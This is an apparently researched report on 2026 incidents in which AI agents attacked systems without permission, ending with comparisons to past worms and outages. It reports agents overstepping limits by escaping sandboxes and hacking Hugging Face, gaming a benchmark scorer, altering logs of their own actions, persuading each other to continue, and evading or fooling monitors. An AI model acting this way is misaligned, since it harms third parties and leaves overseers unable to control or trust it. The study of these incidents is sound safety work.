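AISI also tested Astra, using simulations of difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, or 12 percent, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise. In some of these runs, it invented identities to win the trust of open-source programmers and get malicious code into their projects. AISI found that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

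Both results can be right, because Astra may respect the kinds of limit that OpenAI tested but still treat an internet connection as allowed if its instructions don't mention it. When AISI's instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, the attacks fell to 2 in 500 runs, one thirtieth of the earlier rate. Astra often asked for permission first, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only an automated reply. It also often suspected, correctly, that the environment was a simulation.

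OpenAI also replayed 54,218 real tasks from its own staff and let Astra take the next turn. A monitor flagged 34 of these turns, about one in 1,600, for behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, compared with 73 for Sol. A company that gave Astra 10,000 similar tasks a day could expect about six such turns.

In one flagged case, a user asked for an hourly helper to fix failing tests. Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected systems and turned off the requirement to approve each action. An agent can widen other agents' access this way by choosing permissive settings, without breaking into anything.

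### METR's report on four AI companies

Laboratory scenarios don't show whether agents would do the same at work. METR tried to find out for its first Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026 and covering February and March. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information such as how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

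METR asked whether the agents working inside these companies could secretly start a rogue deployment. It concluded that they "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal one. Commentators have described the three parts of its argument as means, motive and opportunity.

The evidence of what agents could do came from six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges (one was to hack METR's systems) and the companies' accounts of how they used agents. Agents finished software projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent's actions.

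METR judged the agents' motives mainly from real incidents, cheating in its own tests and what the companies' training rewarded. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment, which would include the blackmail study. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which they had taken "egregious actions to gain long-term power".

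An AI's opportunity to act without permission depended on the companies' monitors, which had caught many instances of harmful behaviour but varied in quality. One METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic posing as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. Monitors that also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the attempt almost immediately. The best models had to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, so a monitor could read that reasoning, the equivalent of the researcher's notes.

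This is largely why METR thought that a rogue deployment would not last. The agents could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if people were determined to shut it down. But someone would have had to start investigating first. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

Robert Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, put the finding more strongly than METR did. He said that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start minimal rogue deployments "in pursuit of their own independent goals". METR qualified the finding with the word "plausibly" in its summary, and the misconduct it described there served tasks that people had assigned.

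The reassuring half of METR's conclusion now has weaker support, because it relied on readable reasoning and there is now less of that to read. According to OpenAI, Astra can do far more than earlier models without writing out its reasoning, and can sometimes evade monitors when testers tell it to. However, OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and thinks that most highly destructive actions would be visible even without written reasoning.

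### Finishing a task or seeking power

Researchers broadly agree that agents have broken rules, but disagree about what this shows. Some think developers have rewarded success so heavily that models treat every barrier as another problem to solve. Others see the rule-breaking as an early sign of AI that acquires power and would try to keep it.

The first reading, that agents are only overeager, explains most of the evidence so far. If it is right, a clear instruction should restrain an agent, as one did in AISI's test and in the shutdown experiments. Different training should also change an agent's behaviour, as it apparently did between Sol and Astra. OpenAI attributes most misconduct in its coding tasks to eagerness and to models assuming that anything not forbidden is allowed.

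Anthropic reached a similar view after investigating four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during hacking exercises. It found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. It blamed recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted evidence in whatever way let them continue.

Some of Anthropic's experiments fit this reading less well. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 had been writing that its surroundings were a simulation. Anthropic's researchers restarted it at various points in the incident and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that its surroundings were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When questioned afterwards, it was more likely to acknowledge possible harm if the researchers told it that no outside observer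 would see the answer.

This suggests that a model's stated reasons are a poor guide to what drives it, but it doesn't show a wish for lasting power. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time. How often training could produce such behaviour is also unsettled. Anthropic looked for a cause in training and found no single one, and biased reasoning did not become more common as training went on. That is weak evidence against the idea that rewards for success fully explain the behaviour.

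People who worry about power-seeking can reasonably reply that Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on an AI wanting power for its own sake. An agent that steals a password to finish a task is doing what he predicted, on a small scale. As agents take on jobs that last for months, they could keep such access for a very long time, even if they use it only until the task is finished.

So the two sides are partly describing the same behaviour in different words. They differ over what happens when access is irrelevant to the task, or when the task is over.

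### An experiment that could separate them

In nearly all the tests so far, agents could get access that would help them succeed, so both readings predict the same behavior. A better experiment would vary what the access is useful for.

| Situation | An agent that only wants to finish the task | An agent that seeks lasting power |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden access would help with the task | May take it | May take it |
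| Forbidden access is useless for the task | Leaves it alone | May take it |
| The task is over and the agent still has the access | Gives it up when asked | Tries to keep or hide it |
| Keeping the access lowers the agent's score | Gives up the access | Accepts a lower score |

The second row needs a control for carelessness. Astra gave the hourly helper more access than the job required, but it could have done so because switching everything on is less work than choosing. Researchers could offer two kinds of access that the task doesn't require and that are equally easy to take, one that outlasts the task and one that expires with it. A careless agent should take both about equally often, while an agent seeking lasting power should take the lasting kind more often.

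To test whether training explains the rule-breaking, a developer could train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one only for success and penalising the other for every unauthorised step. If rewards for success are the cause, the first copy should break rules more often when that helps with the task, and neither should try to gain access that doesn't help.

Researchers would need many runs. If an agent never takes useless access in 1,000 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3 percent, and a company might run millions of tasks. A bigger problem is that a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. Researchers could vary how real the environment looks, as Anthropic did, but they couldn't rule this out. When Apollo Research tested Astra at its highest reasoning setting, the model mentioned that it might be in a test in about half of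 the runs. Good behaviour would therefore prove much less than a model giving up part of its score to keep useless access, which would be strong evidence of power-seeking.

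## Incidents in which AI agents entered systems without permission

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their sandboxes and took over part of the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told the agents to attack the network. OpenAI later published a technical report and let outside researchers read more than a thousand of the agents' transcripts, so the public knows far more about this incident than about the others in this section.

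### An evaluation without the usual safeguards

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can turn a known flaw into a break-in. OpenAI wanted to find the upper limit of its models' abilities, so it switched off the filters that stop customers from using the models for hacking. It also left out the standing instructions and automatic review of risky actions that customers' agents have. It had monitors that could read agents' written reasoning and warn of misconduct, but it didn't run them on these evaluations, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

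About 95 percent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release. OpenAI had trained it to be very persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone in a sandbox with no direct internet connection. But the agents could install software from a shared package server called Artifactory, which could reach the internet.

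Many of the tasks were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. On average, an unsolved task came up about 47 times as often as one of the others. An agent with an impossible task was told to use only the flaw it was given, and in many cases its budget let it work for days. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that those allowed to reason the longest were the most likely to exceed the limits set for them.

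### The warnings before the attack

Agents had already been misusing the package server for two months. On 12 May, during training, one of them left a note there asking whether any other agent had a file it was missing, and others soon began leaving notes too. On 26 May agents used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, an OpenAI team noticed the notes and the forbidden internet access. On 26 June agents gained administrator rights over the server.

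The next day, a monitoring tool warned of suspicious scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. They had reached this essentially correct explanation two weeks before any agent ran a command on Hugging Face's servers. But the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run, according to OpenAI's technical report.

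The run went on until the agents' traffic knocked out the server on 4 July. This time responders found an administrator account the agents had created. They took the server offline and replaced it, which also erased the messages. OpenAI restarted its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and by the end of the next day agents had found a new way to exchange messages and a new way onto the internet. OpenAI says the leaders of the response had not understood how significant the message board was.

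Setting up a new server couldn't undo what the research model had learned. OpenAI had trained the model while the message board and internet access were available, and had sometimes unintentionally rewarded agents for probing off-limits systems. This probing became more common during at least one training run. The new server was clean at first, but not for long, because OpenAI then connected the same model to it.

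### How the agents worked together

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

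OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 were probably no more than 6 percent of the total. But 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and more than 90 percent of them took part.

One explanation is that agents found the board while looking for ways to cheat, so the agents on it were already the most willing to do so. Another is that the messages changed what agents would do. OpenAI describes a case in which an agent stopped because its instructions didn't cover attacking Hugging Face. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first continued as if it had received permission. Most of these agents shared the same weights, and they could also persuade each other to act.

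The agents divided up the work much as people might, by claiming jobs, asking others to hold off, and vetoing plans. One agent with an especially large budget gave out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some agents ran tests that were likely to ruin their own chance of success, because the results would help the others. The agents often coordinated poorly. They overwrote each other's work, and one allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, received none, and went ahead. METR still thinks the group reached several goals that a single agent of similar ability probably would not have reached, even if it had worked for much longer.

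The large-budget agent had taken over from the one that started the board. Both had the same task, and the older agent, which had less time left, handed over its notes. In this way, a project on the board could outlast every agent working on it without any of them trying to survive. This weakens the reassuring argument that agents that want only a good score have no use for other people's computers once the task is over.

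The attack took about three days. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet. Early the next morning, agents took private data from one of the company's servers, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. Within 13 hours they had administrator access to several clusters (groups of servers that work together).

At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators of the attack. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process ended them. On 13 July, Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents, a much smaller group than it would have faced two days earlier. Neither company has claimed credit for stopping the agents on 12 July.

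### What the agents wanted

Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out the secret texts that prove success on an ExploitGym task. They didn't just submit them, because they had read the benchmark's published description and expected a second check on whether they had used the flaw they were given. OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have had full marks days earlier, and the attack on Hugging Face did not raise their scores.

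METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked so that they could defeat it. They hoped to find clues in Hugging Face's private data. Some agents also worked on replacing the programs they were supposed to attack and on altering the records of their own actions. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained small alterations.

OpenAI's first public account, on 21 July, was slightly different. It described models that were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" and broke in to get the answers (OpenAI, 2026). Both motives were present. METR had an AI sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and found that 97 were interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' past attempts, 66 in getting credentials or shared computers more generally, and 21 in helping the group. An agent could have several reasons.

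The 66 are the closest thing in the incident to evidence that the agents wanted access in general. Many of the agents were collecting access before they had any clear idea of how they would use it, as the argument about instrumental goals would lead one to expect. But the agents expected wider access to help with the scoring problem, so the 66 don't show that they sought lasting power.

The agents generally understood that they had gone beyond their task. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were taking part. A few refused. Others objected inconsistently. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the message as manipulation, even though the email would have gone out through a computer that agents had already hacked.

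METR searched the transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered telling a person, and none did. Some decided it wasn't their job, and some saw no way to do it. An owner therefore can't count on one agent in a large group to report the others, even when several have written that the behaviour is wrong.

### Discovery and damage

Hugging Face noticed the intruders before OpenAI did. The AI system that Hugging Face uses to sort its security alerts picked out the attack from routine alerts. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* reports roughly 17,600 actions by the intruders, the last on the afternoon of 13 July, after Hugging Face had cut off their access. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. The company had told the police, but it didn't yet know whose agents had carried out the attack or which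 model they ran on.

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its role only because agents had meanwhile attacked its own research systems. An alarm about those systems on 19 July led responders to a store of stolen Hugging Face credentials. On 20 July, nine days after agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, the two companies realised that they were investigating the same incident.

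The agents had run commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They took passwords and keys for several of the company's services, some internal data, and four private collections of source code. They also used four accounts that belonged to customers of other online services. Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets it offers to the public, and checked that its published software was clean. This greatly limited the damage, because a hidden change to a popular model could have reached the many firms that download models from Hugging Face. Agents proposed a change to one of the company's private programs, but no release included it.

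When Hugging Face investigated the attack, it first tried commercial models, but they refused to analyse the attack logs because their safety filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. It instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers.

The agents had gained administrator control of a research cluster at OpenAI by 19 July. The same day, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator rights over the package server. Responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut 311 areas of the server that agents had used for messages, and rebuilt the cluster. By 23 July the responders believed they had shut down everything running on the research model's family, but six days later they found one more version still in use. OpenAI says the incident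 did not affect its customers' data.

### How far to trust the findings

METR's team spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits. OpenAI limited them to examining the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and most of the training that shaped the model. OpenAI had also locked away the research model, so the team couldn't run it to test whether its agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

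There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so the researchers had AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. They made mistakes that the researchers missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. METR saw no sign that the agents doing the reading lied, but isn't confident that it would have noticed.

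The number of messages comes from a copy of the message board, and OpenAI's and Hugging Face's records support the main events of the attack. The figures for motives are less certain because they depend on an AI's reading of other AIs' reasoning, and METR had no time to check them closely. The finding that the AIs almost never tried to deceive people is probably the least certain, since successful deception would be the hardest to find.

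OpenAI could also remove confidential details from METR's report, though METR says that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. METR admits that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of its editing decisions. The technology newsletter Platformer pointed out that OpenAI didn't have to make this much public. The public record of such incidents therefore depends heavily on which companies choose to look for them and publish what they find.

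### Cases at the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic

A few days after OpenAI's disclosure, AISI also had an incident while testing several models on hacking exercises between 25 and 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the organisation had turned off some safety filters and given the agents open internet access to see the most they could do.

In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 of the 19 actions that AISI counted to agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in the most serious case, agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people online to pressure its maintainer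 into accepting it. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes the attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

AISI noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July and began investigating within an hour, Cyber Daily reports. It then ended the tests. This was a far better response than OpenAI's in June, though AISI had only 122 runs to watch, and the activity had gone on for up to three days. AISI had not expected behaviour this severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*.

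The agents had no explicit instructions about what they must not do on the internet, which AISI lists as a possible cause and the law firm Pinsent Masons highlights. AISI's later tests of GPT-6 Astra suggest that a clear ban helps, but they used a different model in a simulation, so they can't show how many of the 19 actions a ban would have prevented. A ban also would not have been enough for OpenAI's agents, which already had instructions to use only the assigned flaw.

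Besides the four attacks during hacking exercises, Anthropic reported a second group of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). During evaluations and ordinary work inside the company, Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

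One of Anthropic's incidents shows that an agent needs little skill to cause trouble. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police had marked it as spam, so it probably wasted very little of their time, but they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune. Anthropic said the overall impact of its incidents was minimal, and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

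These cases are unlikely to be the only ones. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, got out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That category is much broader than entering other people's systems, and we can't calculate a rate because nobody knows how many tasks agents completed without trouble in the same period. Still, the incidents make it harder to treat Hugging Face as a freak event. METR also notes that other companies' agents have set up message boards of their own.

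### The incidents and the five claims

The table compares four of the cases with the claims that the scenario depends on.

| Case | Entry | Privileges | Machines reached | Against the owners' wishes | Persistence after discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Broke in | Administrator on several clusters | At least 41 servers | Yes | No: Hugging Face cut the agents off |
| OpenAI's research systems | Invited into sandboxes, then broke out | Administrator | A package server and a research cluster | Yes | For a while: agents regained control after the first clean-up |
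| AISI's tests | Tried and failed | None known | None known | Yes | No: AISI ended the tests |
| Philadelphia police website | Sent in a false tip | None beyond using the site | One website | Yes | None reported |

In a single attack, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, gained wide privileges, reached dozens of machines and acted against the owner's wishes. The attack is the strongest evidence so far that all of this can happen together outside a laboratory. The agents stayed mostly within one company, though, so the attack was much smaller than the scenario, which involves many thousands of computers with many owners.

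The agents were also easy to remove once somebody acted. OpenAI reports no case of an agent copying the model's weights to an outside computer, so the agents that broke into other systems still needed OpenAI's hardware to run and had not fully escaped. The events inside OpenAI are more worrying, because agents came back after the company had rebuilt the server, and agents on a second model could use what the first had left behind. However, OpenAI was still starting new agents at the time, so this was more a failure to stop starting them than a failure to remove an AI that resisted.

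No agent in the four cases took over the job of existing software, such as an invoicing program or a security product, and kept doing it. The incidents are therefore good evidence about what agents may do with access, but they provide very little evidence about firms that choose to hand over their software's work to an agent.

### A warning or a failure of containment

OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". It believes capable agents can now get around technical barriers, cooperate through unapproved channels, and take dangerous actions that no person directed. It expects other models, including open-weight ones, to reach similar abilities soon. Writers who share this view think the public response has been too calm. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* argues that few people seem ready to acknowledge the implications (its author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic). Dario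 Amodei has gone further, extrapolating from the incident to a takeover of the internet.

Critics blame OpenAI's carelessness for what others describe as the actions of a rogue AI. OpenAI trained a model to be persistent, accidentally rewarded it for cheating, and gave it hacking tasks that were sometimes impossible. It turned off the filters, left its best monitors off, and let the run continue after the problem had been correctly diagnosed. Critics argue that the agents did roughly what their training had prepared them to do, and that words like "rogue" and "escape" distract from the people responsible. The expert at Loughborough University made a similar point in warning against treating poor containment as evidence that the agents chose to escape.

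Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from OpenAI. When it repeated the evaluation with the instructions and software that ChatGPT's customers get, the models' tendency to attack other systems fell by a factor of more than 100. It also calculated that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The first message board, in May, required no hacking because OpenAI had given the agents a shared login that let them write to the server.

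The more cynical view, that the companies are advertising, is a poor explanation of the event. Hugging Face had detected the attack, reported it to the police and published an account before anybody knew that OpenAI was involved. OpenAI also paused some of its training and put its largest planned run on hold, which would be expensive to do for publicity. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, told Straight Arrow in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's statement was "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second", which may be a fair description of its tone.

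The two main readings, that the incident was negligence and that it was a warning about AI agents, are largely compatible. Negligence explains why the agents had the opportunity, and the warning is about what they did with it. Whoever was negligent is to blame, but other people still need to know how the agents behaved. The behaviour is no less dangerous if training produced it, because developers everywhere want persistent agents and often reward them for results. The distinction made little practical difference to Hugging Face, which had no say in how OpenAI ran its tests and needed to make the same repairs to its servers either way.

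The two readings lead to different predictions about stronger models. If carelessness was the main cause, ordinary precautions such as separate networks, working monitors, and staff who stop a run at the first alarm should be enough for those models too. If the agents' ability was the main cause, the same precautions will fail more often as models improve. The incident somewhat supports the second prediction, because OpenAI had tested its sandbox and the agents got out through flaws that neither OpenAI nor the server's maker knew about. But it can't settle the matter, because nobody had switched on the safeguards that OpenAI now relies on. A similar break-out at a company that was running its monitors and had acted on the first warning would be much harder to blame on carelessness.

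## Comparison with past worms, compromised updates and outages

The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached at least 41 servers. Programs without AI have reached or disabled millions of computers, sometimes within minutes. Their history gives a rough scale for judging two of the scenario's claims, that an AI could reach many machines and that people could not remove it.

### How many machines, how fast and for how long

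Some infection counts are more reliable than others. The US congressional auditor GAO (1989) could give only a "reported" number for the Morris worm, which a graduate student released on the early internet in 1988. Researchers often count later infections by internet address, which can mislead badly because one computer may appear under many addresses. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports traces of Conficker, a worm that attacked Windows computers from late 2008, from 223 million addresses in 2009 alone. The number of infected computers was far smaller. *Conficker Group Offers Roadmap For Stopping Worm* (Schwartz, 2011) gives a peak of 15 million "by some estimates", and ICANN (2010), which coordinates the internet's naming system, notes that estimates varied widely.

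Mirai built a botnet out of small internet-connected devices, such as cameras and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) combines several kinds of measurement to estimate the botnet's size. eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet* summarises how it grew and shrank.

The figures for the other cases come from victims, suppliers and officials. The UK's National Audit Office investigated WannaCry, a worm that locked files and demanded payment. The shipping company Maersk described its recovery from NotPetya, which destroyed data. SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, counted the customers that had installed its compromised updates, not their computers. Microsoft estimated how many Windows machines crashed after a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike.

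| Case | Machines reached or disabled | Speed | Removal or recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | Up to 6,000 (GAO) | Hours (GAO) | Gone from most sites after two days (GAO) |
| Conficker, 2008 | 15 million, by some estimates (Schwartz) | Months (Asghari and colleagues) | Nearly a million still infected after six years (Asghari and colleagues) |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 (Antonakakis and colleagues) | Nearly 65,000 in the first 20 hours (eSecurity Planet) | About 100,000 left three months after the peak (eSecurity Planet) |
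| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 (National Audit Office) | Under a day before a researcher triggered its off switch (National Audit Office) | About a week of disruption in English hospitals (National Audit Office) |
| NotPetya at Maersk, 2017 | 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers (Maersk) | Hours (Maersk) | Ten days to reinstall them (Maersk) |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | Fewer than 18,000 customers (SolarWinds) | About three months of compromised updates (SolarWinds) | Undiscovered for more than eight months (SolarWinds) |
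| CrowdStrike, 2024 | 8.5 million (Microsoft) | 78 minutes (CrowdStrike) | About 99 percent working again after ten days (CrowdStrike) |

The largest cases therefore involve around ten million machines, although looser estimates for ILOVEYOU, an email worm from 2000, run to tens of millions. Ordinary software reaches far more machines. Windows runs on over a billion, and Microsoft can send an update to most of them.

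The share of computers affected is a poor guide to the harm. The Morris worm may have infected a tenth of the 60,000 computers then on the internet, while CrowdStrike's update crashed less than 1 percent of Windows machines. But many of the machines that crashed belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals, so the update caused far more disruption.

### Many machines with the same flaw

A worm can exploit one flaw on every machine that has it, so its author has to do the hard work only once. The Morris worm relied mainly on two flaws in widely used software and on weak passwords. Conficker began with a single flaw in every version of Windows. Microsoft had already published a repair, but a few months later, in January 2009, a third of all machines still lacked it. WannaCry appeared two months after Microsoft repaired the flaw it used.

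An AI on the intrusion route could reach many owners' computers this way, but the flaw alone isn't enough. Conficker's first version could infect a machine only if it was online, unrepaired and not behind a firewall, which filters incoming connections. Of the roughly one billion PCs in use at the time, about 330 million would have lacked the repair. Even the estimate of 15 million infections is less than 5 percent of those.

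Mirai's growth also slowed abruptly. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* reports that it doubled every 76 minutes in its early hours. At that rate, it would have grown from 65,000 devices to 8.5 million in about nine hours. Instead it levelled off at 200,000 to 300,000, and peaked only two months later, after people had released new variants. Palisade's projection of 13,000 AI copies in 12 hours assumes no such slowdown.

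### One supplier that updates many machines

Computers are set up to accept updates from their software suppliers, so anyone who controls a supplier's updates doesn't have to search for vulnerable machines. Attackers whom the US government identified as Russian intelligence broke into SolarWinds and hid their own code in updates to its Orion software, which customers then installed. NotPetya entered many firms through an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, then spread from machine to machine inside each firm.

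CrowdStrike accidentally made Windows machines crash with a faulty update to its security software, which runs with very high privileges. The update disabled about 109,000 machines a minute on average, while Mirai took over about 54 a minute in its first 20 hours.

The owners had given all three suppliers access to their computers. An AI that writes and ships updates without review would have the same reach, and so would an intruder that gained control of it. SolarWinds and NotPetya show how a break-in can be combined with trusted access. In each case, the attackers broke into one supplier, and its customers installed the compromised updates because they trusted it.

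CrowdStrike knew what was wrong with its update and withdrew it in 78 minutes, but many machines couldn't start properly and download the correction, so technicians had to repair them by hand. In a story like "CyberChain Reaction", an AI that used the machines would have to keep them running, so the vendor might still be able to send a repair unless the AI also controlled the updates.

The SolarWinds attackers used only a small part of their access. The White House said they had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6 percent of the customers that could have installed the altered software. They probably wanted to stay hidden, and breaking further into each network took skilled work. An AI that could do this work itself might exploit many more victims at once, though attacking more of them would also give defenders more chances to notice.

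### Infections that outlast the attack

Conficker comes close to the awkward case for the *Playbook*'s scale, an unwanted program that sits on a million computers and does very little. It turned off Windows updates and popular antivirus products, and blocked access to security websites. Every day, infected computers also checked 250 internet addresses for new instructions from its creators.

In early 2009 companies, researchers and the organisations that run internet addresses formed a working group to block every address the worm could use for updates. The group made small mistakes twice in March, which let the worm's authors update part of the botnet. The new version could choose from 50,000 addresses a day. The authors later used it to sell fake antivirus software to nearly a million people. But the working group mostly cut the authors off from the botnet, and they eventually abandoned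 the worm.

Removing Conficker from infected computers was much less successful. Asghari and colleagues compared 62 countries and found that national clean-up centres had made no visible difference. The infections seemed to disappear even more slowly than people replaced computers running the old Windows XP system.

This is good evidence that cutting off an attacker doesn't clean the machines. It is weaker evidence that people couldn't have cleaned them, because some internet providers may have decided that a disarmed worm wasn't worth the trouble. They would presumably try harder against an AI that was doing damage. Neglect was still harmful, since some networks with Conficker infections also had GameoverZeus, a botnet that criminals were actively using.

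### Control of physical equipment

Stuxnet, which came to light in 2010, took control of machinery as well as computers. It reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, probably on portable drives, since the plant's control systems were not connected to the internet. It changed how the centrifuges ran while the operators' screens showed nothing wrong. The security company Symantec counted about 100,000 infected computers worldwide, but Stuxnet was built to sabotage only one arrangement of equipment. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group, estimated that Stuxnet may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

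Chin and colleagues would call this a failure in the sensing part of the control loop. The operators could have stopped the centrifuges at any time, but they had no reason to think they should.

Stuxnet's builders needed detailed knowledge of one plant, which limits how far one can generalize from the example. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) conclude in *SoK*, a review of AI in critical infrastructure, that AI can reduce the effort of moving from office computers to industrial equipment. The attacker would still need to understand the equipment, the physical process and the particular site. An AI that controlled a power company's office computers would therefore not automatically control its power stations.

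### People who don't intervene

Operators can also lose control of a system that nobody has attacked. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies a safety engineering method that traces accidents to failures of control instead of broken parts. In its hypothetical worked example, an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag planned bombings, and staff check samples of both what the agent flags and what it ignores.

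The staff could lose control of this system in several ways:

- They misjudge the agent's error rate from the samples, and so make the wrong correction or none.
- They add a keyword, and the agent's accuracy falls in a way they couldn't have predicted.
- They approve an update too slowly, after the plotters have changed their code words.
- They depend on the agent so much that they keep using its results even when it makes mistakes.

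The agent doesn't have to deceive anyone in these cases, though Barrett and colleagues also consider versions in which it does. They list several reasons people might refuse to take an AI offline even when they know they should: it earns money, essential services need it, powerful people have invested in it, or managers have staked their reputations on it. People may also relax their safeguards after a period without accidents, taking it as proof that the safeguards were unnecessary.

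Nobody at Maersk wanted to keep the NotPetya worm, so the company had only the technical problem of removing it. A firm that uses an AI agent for invoicing might have a working off switch and still spend a week arguing about whether it could operate without the agent.

### Failures that pass between sectors

Thapa and colleagues describe how an AI failure in one kind of infrastructure could affect others. For example, a manipulated forecast of electricity demand could lead a grid operator to make the wrong adjustments. Protective equipment might then disconnect parts of the grid, and services that need power would fail. Automated decisions could spread the failure before people could investigate, and AI systems meant to protect the grid could make the disturbance worse. Separate operators could also fail at the same time if they relied on the same model or update service.

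The review acknowledges that there is little evidence. Of the 226 sources it retained, only 23 dealt with failures spreading between systems, compared with 157 on new abilities for attackers and defenders. These numbers measure what researchers have written about, not how often such failures happen.

Past incidents are better evidence for the danger of shared suppliers than for the danger of chain reactions set off by AI. Airlines, banks and hospitals had trouble on the same morning in July 2024 mainly because they all used CrowdStrike. A hospital with a backup for every other service it depended on could still have lost its computers.

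### The outages of November 2026

After a run of failures in November 2026, some people speculated that the failures had a hidden common cause. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports the following explanations.

| Date | System | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft 365 | In part, a hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft began installing in the summer |
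| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration network | A malfunction, which grounded flights nationwide for more than four hours |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
| 17 November | Apple's online services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Maintenance, which the director of national intelligence tied to security patching |

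The US government said it had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused any of them. Microsoft said its failure did not stem from AI or agents. (Somebody did breach an unclassified CIA system around the same time, but that was a separate incident.)

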